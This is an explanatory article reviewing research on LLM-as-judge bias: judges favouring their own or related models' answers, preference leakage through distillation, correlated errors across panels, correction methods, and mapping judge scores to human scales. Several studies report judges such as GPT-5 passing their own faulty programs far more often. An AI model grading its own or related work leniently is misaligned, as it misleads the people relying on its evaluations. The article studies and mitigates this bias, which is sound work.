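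On LiveCodeBench, 11 of the 12 judges were also clearly more likely to pass failing programs by other models in their family than those by unrelated models. GPT-5's ratio for GPT-oss-120B was 11.9. GPT-oss-120B's ratio for GPT-5 was 9.0, higher than the 6.0 for its own programs. Most of the other judges' ratios were between 1.0 and 1.7.

### Subjective criteria

Pombal and colleagues used HealthBench for a case closer to the help desk. It has 5,000 medical conversations with 48,562 human-written criteria. Some criteria are factual, and others concern things like tone. Some are negative, so an answer that meets them loses points.

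No program can check these criteria, so the study used the majority vote of a panel of five models as the reference, though these models may also be wrong. The panel consisted of the largest model from each family, except that GPT-oss-120B replaced GPT-5. To measure favouritism in points, the study subtracted the panel's score for each candidate from the judge's score, then subtracted the judge's average difference across all candidates to remove general harshness or leniency.

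| Judge | Extra points for itself (out of 100) | Ratio | Ratio with its family removed from the panel | Ratio against models of similar quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.9 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| GPT-5 | 4.6 | 1.54 | 1.67 | 1.38 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.6 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
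| Qwen 3 235B | 0.2 | 1.12 | 1.14 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.2 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 30B | −0.5 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| GPT-oss-120B | −1.1 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −1.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −2.1 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.99 |

Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11 extra points, although its ratio was only 1.16, because it is a poor judge that makes many errors. It passed 56% of its own failures and 48% of unrelated models'. It also gave the two larger Gemma models 8.5 and 5.8 extra points. A tendency to score everyone alike, which would overrate weak candidates, can't fully explain these results. The panel rated both Llama models below Gemma 3 4B, yet Gemma 3 4B gave them only 0.5 and 1.6 extra points.

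GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points higher than the panel did, enough to change the order of closely matched models. Some of this difference may be deserved, because the two Claude judges also scored it between 1 and 2 points higher than the panel did.

The Llama judges showed no favouritism. Both had ratios well below 1, and Maverick scored itself slightly lower than the panel did. Scout scored itself 2.6 points higher, but five unrelated judges scored it even higher.

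Using a panel as the reference can hide favouritism, because the panel may include the judge itself or another model from its family. When Pombal and colleagues removed each judge's family from the panel, GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67. The other judges' ratios hardly changed. The ratio also depends on the comparison models. Claude Haiku seemed slightly harsh on itself when compared with all unrelated models, with a ratio of 0.90, but its ratio was 1.13 when compared with models of similar quality. A result this close to 1 is weak evidence in either direction.

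### Which criteria are most affected

A regression on 400 HealthBench conversations estimated which criteria make judges most likely to favour their own answers. HealthBench tags many criteria with a theme. Compared with untagged criteria, those tagged "communication" multiplied the effect of judging one's own answer, measured in odds, by 6.5. The multiplier was 2.2 for emergency referrals, 2.1 for global health and 1.5 for complex responses. Negative criteria, such as "is overly verbose", had a much smaller effect (1.08). The length of the criterion made no clear difference.

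The result for communication is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 38. HealthBench also labels each criterion by the quality it measures, and there was no extra favouritism on criteria labelled "communication quality". The help-desk company has reason to check its tone criteria for favouritism, but not to assume that they are several times as biased as the rest.

### Checklists compared with scores and pairs

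Pombal and colleagues compared the three forms of judging on IFEval, using the nine open models. Pairwise comparison clearly showed the most favouritism, while checklist grading and pointwise scoring showed about the same amount as each other. Asking about one criterion at a time produced slightly more favouritism than asking about all of them at once.

The pointwise and pairwise prompts both listed the same criteria. The pointwise prompt asked what fraction of them the answer met, such as 2/3, instead of asking for a typical helpfulness rating out of 10. The comparison therefore shows only the effect of the grading format, not how much a company gains by replacing a vague question with specific criteria.

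The study also used the IFEval checklist scores to decide which of two answers was better. When a judge overrated its own losing answer, the result was a tie in 88% to 98% of cases, depending on the judge. In the rest, the judge put the losing answer ahead.

### Committees and disputed criteria

Pombal and colleagues then had the largest judge from each of the five families vote on every criterion, this time using GPT-5 for its family. The table shows the ratio for each judge's own answers, first when it judges alone and then when the majority decides.

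| Member | IFEval, alone | IFEval, committee | LiveCodeBench, alone | LiveCodeBench, committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 1.10 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 0.97 | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 1.19 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

On LiveCodeBench, the committee clearly reduced the ratio for four of the five members. On IFEval, no member's change was large enough to rule out chance. The committee was at least as accurate on IFEval as each member alone.

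The remaining 4.18 for GPT-5 is probably not all favouritism. GPT-5 has one vote in five, so at least two unrelated judges must also pass a faulty GPT-5 program for the committee to pass it. GPT-5's mistakes may be harder to spot. Those of the Gemma and Llama models may be easier, which would explain why these models' ratios fall below 1. The judges also share some errors, which voting can't correct. On tests that every candidate failed, the right verdict is always "no", yet the five judges' verdicts agreed more than chance would predict.

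Dropping the criteria on which judges disagree most also reduced the average ratio on IFEval. This takes little extra work once several judges have scored the answers. On a subjective checklist, it could remove criteria the company cares about, since judges tend to disagree more about tone than about deadlines. If a person decided the disputed cases instead, those criteria would stay in the score.

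More reasoning didn't reduce the favouritism. GPT-5's ratio on IFEval was 1.71 with low reasoning effort and 1.60 with high effort, a difference well within the margin of error. Claude Sonnet's ratio was 0.98 at its default setting and about 1.6 at all three reasoning levels, although reasoning raised its accuracy from 84% to 92%.

### Studies that find little favouritism or the reverse

Not every study finds that judges favour models from their own family. Mukherjee and colleagues tested for this bias on 405 answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Three models had answered every question: Llama 3.1 405B, a Qwen 3 model and Sarvam-M, an Indian model. For each question, the test measures how far a judge rates the answer from its own family's model above or below its average rating for the three answers. It then subtracts the same figure for the human ratings, which leaves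 the difference between the judge and the humans. Finally, it subtracts the average of that difference for judges from other families. This controls for human opinion and for any general tendency among judges to favour a particular model.

The remaining difference was close to zero, at 0.028 standard deviations in favour of Sarvam-M, 0.035 against Qwen and 0.008 against Llama. Shuffling which judges belonged to which family often produced differences at least as large. The judges gave pointwise scores, not checklist verdicts, and there were only 135 questions, so the test could have missed a modest preference.

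The story-feedback study, *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, used pairwise comparison. Besides the Qwen judge that was harsher on its own family, it had a Gemma 2 judge and a Llama 3.1 judge. Gemma models won 3.8 percentage points more often with the Gemma judge than with the other two judges, and Llama models won 2.6 points more often with the Llama judge than with the other two. But the Qwen judge favoured the Llama models almost as much as the Llama judge did. The Llama judge therefore looks biased mostly because the Gemma judge rated the Llama models unusually low, which can skew the comparison when there are only three judges.

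Favouritism also appears when models judge image captions. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models that accept images write captions for 4,500 photographs. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions from 0 to 100, once with human-written reference captions and once without, producing about 1.3 million scores in total.

To separate preference from quality, they first rescaled each judge's average scores for the 12 candidates to the same mean and spread. They then compared the 12 judges' results for each candidate. A value of 1 means that a judge rated a candidate one standard deviation above the judges' average. All 12 models favoured their own captions, with or without the human-written ones. With the human-written captions, the values for the models' own captions ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL to 3.02 for InternVL2.5, close to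 the highest value possible with 12 judges.

These values show the direction of a preference better than its size, because the method stretches small disagreements between judges as much as large ones. One unusual judge can also distort them. Removing LLaVA-1.5, which gave Qwen2.5-VL very low scores, raises Qwen2.5-VL's measured preference for itself from 0.49 to 0.93.

Koyama and colleagues also found preferences within some families. Four of the models, including Molmo, which comes from a different developer, build on Qwen language models. Nine of the 12 ratings these four gave one another were above average. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later LLaVA models, with values of 1.40 and 1.30 when there were no human-written captions. One of these later models reuses LLaVA-1.5's training data and the component that connects its image and language parts.

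A weighted combination of five models, with weights fitted to human ratings, had a self-preference of only 0.15. It agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did alone. On one set of captions, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.564 for the combination and 0.561 for GPT-4o.

Some of the strongest mutual preferences were between models from different companies, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2. Koyama and colleagues can't say whether similar training data or similar designs caused this, because developers of closed models don't publish those details.

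## Why judges favour related models, and how to choose a judge or panel

Judges may favour related models because the text is familiar, because they recognise their own writing, or because similar training gave both models the same style. These explanations overlap, since a model trained on the same data as the judge will tend to write text that the judge can both predict and recognise. Still, the cause affects whether it will help to rewrite the answers, hide which model wrote them or switch to another company's judge.

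### Familiar text

A language model assigns a probability to every token it reads, so researchers can measure how predictable an answer is to a judge. Awuni and colleagues did this for the first 400 characters of each answer. The judges gave a typical token a probability of about 50% in answers from their own family and 25% in answers from other families. They also tended to favour the answer that was more predictable to them.

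When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the same-family effect fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116 on the log-odds scale. This lowered the related candidate's estimated chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 57% to 53%.

This doesn't prove that familiarity causes 61% of the favouritism. An answer may be predictable because it is clear and conventional, which could justify a higher score. Similar training could also make an answer both more predictable to the judge and likely to score higher, without one causing the other. Awuni and colleagues say that a direct test would vary an answer's predictability while keeping its quality the same.

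Other evidence suggests a smaller role for familiarity. Pombal and colleagues compared judges' own answers with other models' answers of similar perplexity, a measure that is low when a text is predictable to a model. Among the most predictable quarter of programs on LiveCodeBench, the nine open judges were still 1.48 times as likely to pass their own failed programs as those of other models. On HealthBench the ratio was only 1.03, but these judges showed little favouritism there even without matching for perplexity.

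*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removes writing style as a factor by having judges assess selections that models made instead of text they wrote. Self-preference was not significant after controlling for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, even though each model had its own pattern of selections, which should have been familiar to it as a judge.

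### Recognising their own work

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models that were better at recognising their own news summaries preferred them more strongly. This finding made self-recognition the best-known explanation for self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues later challenged it by repeating those tests with stand-ins from other models, and found no sign of self-preference. Across all their experiments, a judge's uncertainty when voting on an answer that deserved to lose was similar whether the answer was its own or a stand-in's, with a correlation of 0.85. This suggests that many votes for a judge's own bad answers happen because the question is difficult rather than because the judge recognises its own work.

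Pombal and colleagues found some support for the older explanation. They asked the nine open judges whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for programs that a judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. However, a judge might instead be more likely to claim a program because it looks correct.

Telling judges who wrote an answer has mixed effects. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, judges gave their own work an average of 5.16 when it was labelled as theirs and 4.60 when labelled as another model's. But when Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each medical answer, self-preference fell by about 8%. Hiding the names is therefore sensible but does little to prevent favouritism. The written criteria don't seem to cause it either, because seven of Ansari and colleagues'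 eight judges still favoured their own answers when the prompt contained no criteria.

### Style and training data

Chen and colleagues tested whether style and training data affect self-preference. They first had three unrelated models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) compare the answers, and used the combined verdicts as "gold" judgments. Their measure, the DBG score, is

$$\text{DBG} = \text{judge's win rate for its own answers} - \text{gold win rate for the same answers}$$

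For example, Qwen 2.5 72B slightly underrated its own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B, giving them a win rate of 52.3% when the gold win rate was 54.5%. It would still seem to favour itself if compared only with Llama, which gave Qwen's answers 50.0%. The gold judgments agreed with human annotators 74% of the time in a check on 100 pairs of answers.

To test whether style explains the preference, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style, and left DeepSeek-V3 out of the gold judgments for this test. Rewriting the answers to be more attractive reduced the DBG score of Llama 3.1 8B, before alignment training, from 18.7 points to 7.2. Rewriting them to be humorous reduced the score of Qwen 2.5 7B, after alignment training, from 8.4 to 5.9. Style therefore seems to explain part of the preference, although rewriting can also reduce real differences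 in quality.

To test the effect of training data, the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen on the same 200,000 conversations. Their DBG scores were 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions their developers had trained on their own data. The shared training may have made the models fairer judges, but it probably also made their answers more alike, so each judge had less reason to prefer its own.

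Chen and colleagues also found much more self-preference in small models. Qwen 2.5's DBG score was 41.7 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter version and 2.1 for the 14-billion one. The smaller model's high score may have little to do with favouritism. A judge that guesses at random picks its own answer half the time, so a weak model that deserves very few wins will get a high DBG score just by guessing.

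### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour a model from another developer if that model learned from the judge's outputs. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied this with "student" models trained on answers written by a "teacher" model. Preference leakage occurs when the judge overrates a student because the judge is related to the student's teacher. They distinguish three relationships between judge and teacher:

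- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because its developers fine-tuned it from the other model or trained it on the other's outputs.
- They belong to the same model family.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues then trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B and of Qwen 2.5 14B on each teacher's answers. They started from versions without alignment training, so that the student models would not already have learned from other models' answers. The teachers then judged pairs of students on the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmarks.

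For each student, the excess win rate from its own teacher is

$$\text{excess} = \frac{\text{win rate from its teacher} - \text{average win rate from both teachers}}{\text{average win rate from both teachers}}$$

To calculate the leakage score, take each student's win rate when its own teacher judges, find the percentage by which it exceeds the student's average win rate under both teachers, and average the results for the two students. Suppose each student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does. Each student's average is 50%, so the leakage score is 10/50, or 20%. A score of 20% can therefore mean a 20-point gap between a student's win rates under the two teachers.

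With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, the leakage score was 23.6% for the Mistral students and 27.9% for the Qwen students. With Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. With GPT-4o and Llama, it was −0.1% and 1.7%. All the high scores involve Gemini, so part of the explanation may be that GPT-4o and Llama happen to have similar preferences and Gemini's are different.

Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between judge and teacher, using only the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

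| Relationship between judge and teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a student of the judge wrote the training answers for a new student. The judge favoured this "grandchild" almost as strongly as its own student. In the same-series test, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The different-series test used the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges. Training on a judge's outputs can therefore create a stronger bias than sharing its brand.

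The bias also depends on how the student learns. Training on the teacher's choices between pairs of answers, instead of on answers the teacher wrote, reduced the leakage score to 5.2%. Showing the student four of the teacher's answers as examples, without any training, gave a score of −2.7%. Mixing in other training data also reduced leakage, but there was no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

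The judges favoured their students' answers without being able to recognise them reliably. When asked which answers came from their students, the three judges were right only 30% to 53% of the time, depending on the judge and the format, about as good as guessing. But a small classifier trained for the task correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so each teacher had left traces in its student's writing. Rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced leakage for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, with Gemini 2.0 replacing version 1.5 as a judge. Changing only the wording reduced it to 11.2%.

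A help desk could easily have this problem without knowing it. A small company may have built the second chatbot by training an open model on answers from the help desk's judge, and the chatbot's name would not show this. Choosing a judge from a different company therefore helps, but doesn't guarantee independence.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Judges can also overrate unrelated models whose answers resemble their own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers to 8,707 difficult exam questions as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. They separately used multiple-choice versions of the questions to measure how similar each judge was to each of 39 candidates.

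CAPA, a measure of how similar two models are, works like Cohen's kappa but uses the probabilities that the models give to each option. It is 0 if the models agree only as much as two independent models with the same accuracies would, and 1 if they always agree. Two models therefore get a higher score when they choose the same wrong option than when they choose different wrong options.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After controlling for the candidates' accuracy, the correlation between marks and similarity was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though the small Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama scored 51%.

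This effect can occur even when the judge has no preference for a style. If the judge and a chatbot both misunderstand the returns policy, the judge will accept the chatbot's wrong answer. Goel and colleagues also found that models make more similar mistakes as they improve, so the problem may grow.

Averaging a panel's scores cancels the judges' individual errors but not the error they share. Suppose three judges overrate the first chatbot by 0.7, 0.2 and 0.0 points. Their average overrates it by 0.3 points. Each judge's error is that shared 0.3 plus an individual error (+0.4, −0.1 and −0.3), and the individual errors sum to zero.

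More generally, if the shared error has variance s² and each judge's own error has variance e², the average of k judges has an error variance of

$$s^2 + \frac{e^2}{k}$$

If s and e are both 0.3 points, the typical error is 0.42 points with one judge, 0.35 with three and 0.32 with nine. Adding more judges can never reduce it below 0.3.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much of a panel's error is shared. Nine models from seven families judged whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test had 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and a judge made an error if it disagreed with the majority. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the number of independent judges that k judges are worth is

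$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. Five judges were already worth nearly 2.0, and adding more similar judges could never raise the total above 2.6. Groups of ten human labels were worth about 5.8 independent labels.

The panel of nine judges reached 72.0% accuracy by majority vote, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, and 9.1% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong. When the judges reasoned before answering, their errors became even more correlated (0.456).

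Choosing judges from different companies only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors, which averaged about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. The three highest correlations were all between judges from different companies: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.59), and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3 (0.56). A panel with only the best judge from each family was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, slightly fewer than the full panel.

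On two similar sets of items and on RewardBench, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. On the main set, they scored about the same. But finding the best judge requires human labels or known answers. Without them, a panel is a reasonable choice, since it beat the average judge on the main set by about 4.5 points. More complicated ways of combining the votes hardly helped.

These tasks have fixed answers, so judges may share more or fewer errors when they assess tone. The human majority is also a debatable standard when people disagreed on an item. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

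### Choosing a judge or panel

For the help-desk company, the simplest choice is a single judge from a developer that made none of the three chatbots. This avoids the most obvious favouritism and costs no more than a related judge. The company should also check, as far as the documentation allows, whether any of the chatbots was trained on the judge's outputs. If it can read the judge's token probabilities, it can check whether the judge assigns unusually high probability to one chatbot's answers, which Awuni and colleagues recommend treating as a warning sign.

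A related judge may be more capable than any unrelated one, but whether it is the better choice depends on which models the company is comparing. In Pombal and colleagues' programming test, GPT-5 was the most accurate judge but was far too lenient with its own programs. It would be excellent for comparing two unrelated models, but its leniency would make it a poor choice for comparing itself with a rival.

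A competent unrelated judge is usually the safer choice for average scores over hundreds of questions, because adding questions reduces random errors but not favouritism. For deciding whether a single difficult answer is correct, the stronger judge's accuracy may matter more than avoiding favouritism.

Capable judges differ in how much they favour their own answers. Yang and colleagues tested 20 models on pairs of answers with an obvious difference in quality, and 13 chose the better answer at least 80% of the time. Six of these 13 clearly favoured their own answers in the equal-quality test, four clearly favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. One of these three was an early version of DeepSeek-V3, with a self-preference of 2.4 points. A later version, DeepSeek-V3.2, was equally good at spotting the better answer but had a self-preference of 22.6 points.

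A mixed panel dilutes favouritism that only some of its judges show. In the earlier example, the related judge gave the first chatbot an extra 0.35 points. If that judge is one of five and the other four are neutral, the panel's average rises by only 0.07 points, which is too little to overturn a 0.2-point lead. Pombal and colleagues' committee had a similar effect on the programming problems.

Even with a panel, a chatbot is at a disadvantage if it has no related judge and the other two do. Giving every chatbot one related judge would help, but the biases cancel only if they are equally strong. They were not in Awuni and colleagues' study, where dropping one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of results, depending on the family.

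The company could instead keep the mixed panel but ignore each judge's scores for chatbots related to it. This removes all known favouritism, but it can introduce an error if some judges are harsher than others. Suppose the three chatbots are equally good and each has one related judge. The company ignores the scores in brackets.

| Judge | First chatbot | Second chatbot | Third chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
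| Related to the first | (8) | 8 | 8 |
| Related to the second | 7 | (7) | 7 |
| Related to the third | 6 | 6 | (6) |
| Average of the remaining scores | 6.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 |

The third chatbot seems to be one point better than the first, but only because it lost its harshest score and the first lost its most generous one. Fitting a regression to the remaining scores, with one term for each judge and one for each chatbot, corrects this and gives the chatbots equal scores. In pairwise comparison, the company would leave out any judge related to either answer, so every pair needs at least one judge related to neither. Neither method accounts for hidden relationships, such as those created by training on a judge's outputs.

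With only three chatbots and many judges to choose from, the company has little reason to include a related judge. It could test four or five unrelated judges on about 200 answers that people have rated. Kohli needed roughly that many items for a stable estimate of how many independent judges a panel was equivalent to. If one judge is clearly closest to the human ratings, the company can use it alone. If several are about equally good, it can average the two or three whose errors are least correlated. Using more than five judges would probably add cost without much accuracy.

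### Methods for correcting favouritism

If the company has to use a related judge, it can try to make it fairer. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority of the five choices as the verdict. The idea is that a familiar style is less likely to sway every choice if the judge considers one quality at a time.

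They tried this on the four models with the highest self-preference in their equal-quality test. It reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, and the judges could still spot obvious differences in quality. But LongCat-Flash-Chat's self-preference fell by 69.9%, so the other three must have improved much less on average. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first was less effective and sometimes made self-preference slightly worse.

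The method needs only a new prompt, though the longer judgments cost more to run. Measuring self-preference with equal-quality pairs is also fairly cheap. Scoring 2,000 answers with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $77.81, or about 4 cents per answer, not counting the comparisons that followed. Yang and colleagues estimate that human ratings would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. But the test does not separate a judge's preference for its own answers from a preference for answers from its model family.

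Li and colleagues tested several corrections for preference leakage on pairs of answers with human verdicts. GPT-4 was the judge, and one answer in each pair came from a model trained on OpenAI models' outputs, such as Vicuna. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose that model's answer than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 points without any correction.

| Correction | Difference in error rates |
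|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Changing the prompt | 18.3 |
| Reasoning first | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the answers | 18.7 |
| Automatic calibration | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration with held-out data | 7.3 |

Only contextual calibration, which adjusts the judge's output using a separate set of examples, helped much. Paraphrasing did not help, although removing style reduced leakage in the other experiment. The two experiments used different judges, answers and measures, so the company can't assume that rewriting answers will work for its own judge.

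Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, take a different approach and pull each judge towards the consensus of a panel. UDA stands for Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment, and it needs no human ratings. It changes how pairwise verdicts affect candidates' Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. After each comparison, a candidate's rating R changes according to

$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{old}} + K\,(r-p)$$

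Here r is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, p is the chance of winning that the current ratings predict, and K sets how much one result changes the ratings. In ordinary Elo, K is fixed. UDA uses a small neural network to choose K for each comparison and to replace r with a value between 0 and 1. The network's inputs are numerical representations of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same question, so it can learn to give less weight to a win when the winning answer resembles the judge's own. Training moves each judge's ratings towards the average of all the judges' ordinary Elo ratings.

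Zhang and colleagues used ten models as both judges and candidates. Comparing the models' answers to 500 prompts took 450,000 judgments. Training the network then took eight hours on one consumer graphics card. UDA reduced the typical spread between judges' ratings of the same candidate by 59% on those 500 prompts and by 63% on 100 new ones. On the new prompts, judges' ratings of themselves had ranged from 21% below to 56% above the ratings other judges gave them. UDA narrowed that range to between 15% below and 4% above.

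UDA raised the judges' average correlation with human ratings on the new prompts from 0.651 to 0.812, but averaging the ten judges' uncorrected ratings gave a correlation of 0.89. A company that has already paid for ten judges would do better to average their ratings than to use UDA. UDA makes more sense if the company can afford a panel once and then wants to use a single judge. That judge would still have to answer every new question itself.

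Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of UDA that did not see the judge's own answers. This version made the judges agree even more closely, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510, lower than with no correction. Agreement between judges is therefore a poor test of a correction. If most of the panel prefers long answers, for example, moving every judge towards the consensus will strengthen that bias.

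## Methods for mapping judge scores onto another scale

Even a judge that favours none of the three chatbots may use the ten-point scale differently from people. Its averages of 8.4, 8.2 and 8.0 could correspond to human averages of 7.0, 6.5 and 6.0, or to three numbers above 9. If the help-desk company has some answers scored by both the judge and people, it can use them to work out a map, which is a rule for converting judge scores to the human scale.

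### From anchor set to fixed map

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the reference scale, such as customers' ratings from 1 to 10.
2. Collect an anchor set of answers with ratings on that scale, and have the judge score them.
3. Fit a map from the judge's scores to the ratings.
4. Freeze the map.
5. Apply it to the judge's scores for new answers.

The reference scale determines what a mapped score means. If customers rated the anchors, a mapped 7 is a 7 by customers' standards, and a support manager might have given the same answer a 5. The two scales don't need the same units. In the study by Züfle and colleagues, the judges scored recorded conversations from 0 to 10, while the human scores ran from 0 to 1 and came from a survey that the speakers filled in about their own conversation.

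The anchors should resemble the answers that the judge will score later. Züfle and colleagues provide a fixed set of 32 conversations for every new judge to score. They chose the set by keeping the best of 1,000 random subsets. When they tested a judge, they chose the subset using only the other judges' scores. The lowest human score in the set is 0.641, so it provides little data for fitting the map to very bad conversations.

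The judge should score the anchors with the model version, prompt and scale it will use later, because changing any of these can change its scores. Each quality needs its own map, as Subasic and colleagues recommend, because a judge may score tone too low and completeness too high. They held out 30% of the human-rated items to test the maps.

Freezing the map matters because refitting it to each new batch of scores can hide real changes. If the company matched each month's judge scores to the same human distribution, the average would be the same every month, even if the chatbot had improved. The company can update the map with newly rated anchors, as long as it then uses the new map for all the scores it wants to compare.

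### Matching the two distributions

Suppose the company has ten anchors. Sorted from lowest to highest, the judge's scores are 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9, and the human scores are 2, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9. The sorted lists don't show which human score belongs to which judge score, but matching methods don't use that information.

Range matching sends the judge's lowest score to the lowest human score and its highest to the highest, with a straight line in between:

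$$g(j) = h_{\min} + \frac{j - j_{\min}}{j_{\max} - j_{\min}}\,(h_{\max} - h_{\min})$$

Here j is a judge score, h is a human score and g(j) is the mapped score. The judge's range of 7 to 9 becomes 2 to 9, so an 8 becomes 5.5.

Mean and spread matching is also a straight line, but it matches the average and the standard deviation:

$$g(j) = \bar h + \frac{s_h}{s_j}\,(j - \bar j)$$

The judge's scores average 8.0 with a standard deviation of 0.63, and the human scores average 5.9 with a standard deviation of 1.92. Dividing 1.92 by 0.63 gives about 3, so one point on the judge's scale corresponds to about three on the human scale. Judge scores of 7, 8 and 9 become 2.9, 5.9 and 8.9.

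Quantile matching sends each judge score to the human score at the same percentile:

$$g(j) = F_H^{-1}\big(F_J(j)\big)$$

F_J(j) is the share of anchors that the judge scored at j or lower. The inverse of F_H maps that share to the lowest human score h for which at least that share of the human ratings are h or lower. In the example, 20% of the judge's scores are 7 or lower, and the inverse of F_H maps 20% to 4, so a judge score of 7 becomes 4. Similarly, 8 becomes 7 and 9 stays at 9.

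These results are too generous, because the formula gives every tied answer the highest human score in its block. The six 8s occupy the third to eighth places in the sorted list, where the human scores are 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 7, and the formula gives all of them a 7. It is better to average the human scores in each block:

$$g(j) = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i \in B_j} h_{(i)}$$

where B_j is the set of places that judge score j occupies and n_j is their number. The 7s become the average of 2 and 4, which is 3. The 8s become 6, and the 9s become 8.5.

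| Method | Judge's 7 | Judge's 8 | Judge's 9 | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range matching | 2 | 5.5 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Mean and spread matching | 2.9 | 5.9 | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| Quantile matching, plain formula | 4 | 7 | 9 | 6.8 |
| Quantile matching, averaging tied blocks | 3 | 6 | 8.5 | 5.9 |

The human average is 5.9, so range matching is 0.4 points too low and the plain quantile formula 0.9 too high. Range matching depends heavily on the lowest and highest human scores. If people had given the worst anchor a 4 instead of a 2, range matching would turn an 8 into 6.5 instead of 5.5. With mean and spread matching, the same change would raise the result only from 5.9 to 6.1.

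Quantile matching can fit a curved relationship that a straight line can't, such as when a judge separates bad answers well but gives all the good ones similar scores. But it doesn't determine how to map scores that are missing from the anchors. If the judge later gives a 10, the simplest choice is to treat it like a 9 and map it to 8.5. Mean and spread matching would give 12.0, which the company would have to lower to 10.

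Züfle and colleagues also tried choosing the straight line that minimises the Wasserstein distance between the mapped scores and the human scores.

### Limits of matching

None of these maps can separate the six answers the judge scored 8. More anchors would make their mapped score more precise but wouldn't break the tie.

Using the judge's probabilities for each score breaks such ties. Subasic and colleagues describe a version of quantile matching that maps every possible score and keeps its probability. In the earlier example, the two answers tied at 8 had means of 7.8 and 8.2. Averaging the mapped scores, weighted by their probabilities, gives 0.3 × 3 + 0.6 × 6 + 0.1 × 8.5, or about 5.4, for the first answer and about 6.5 for the second.

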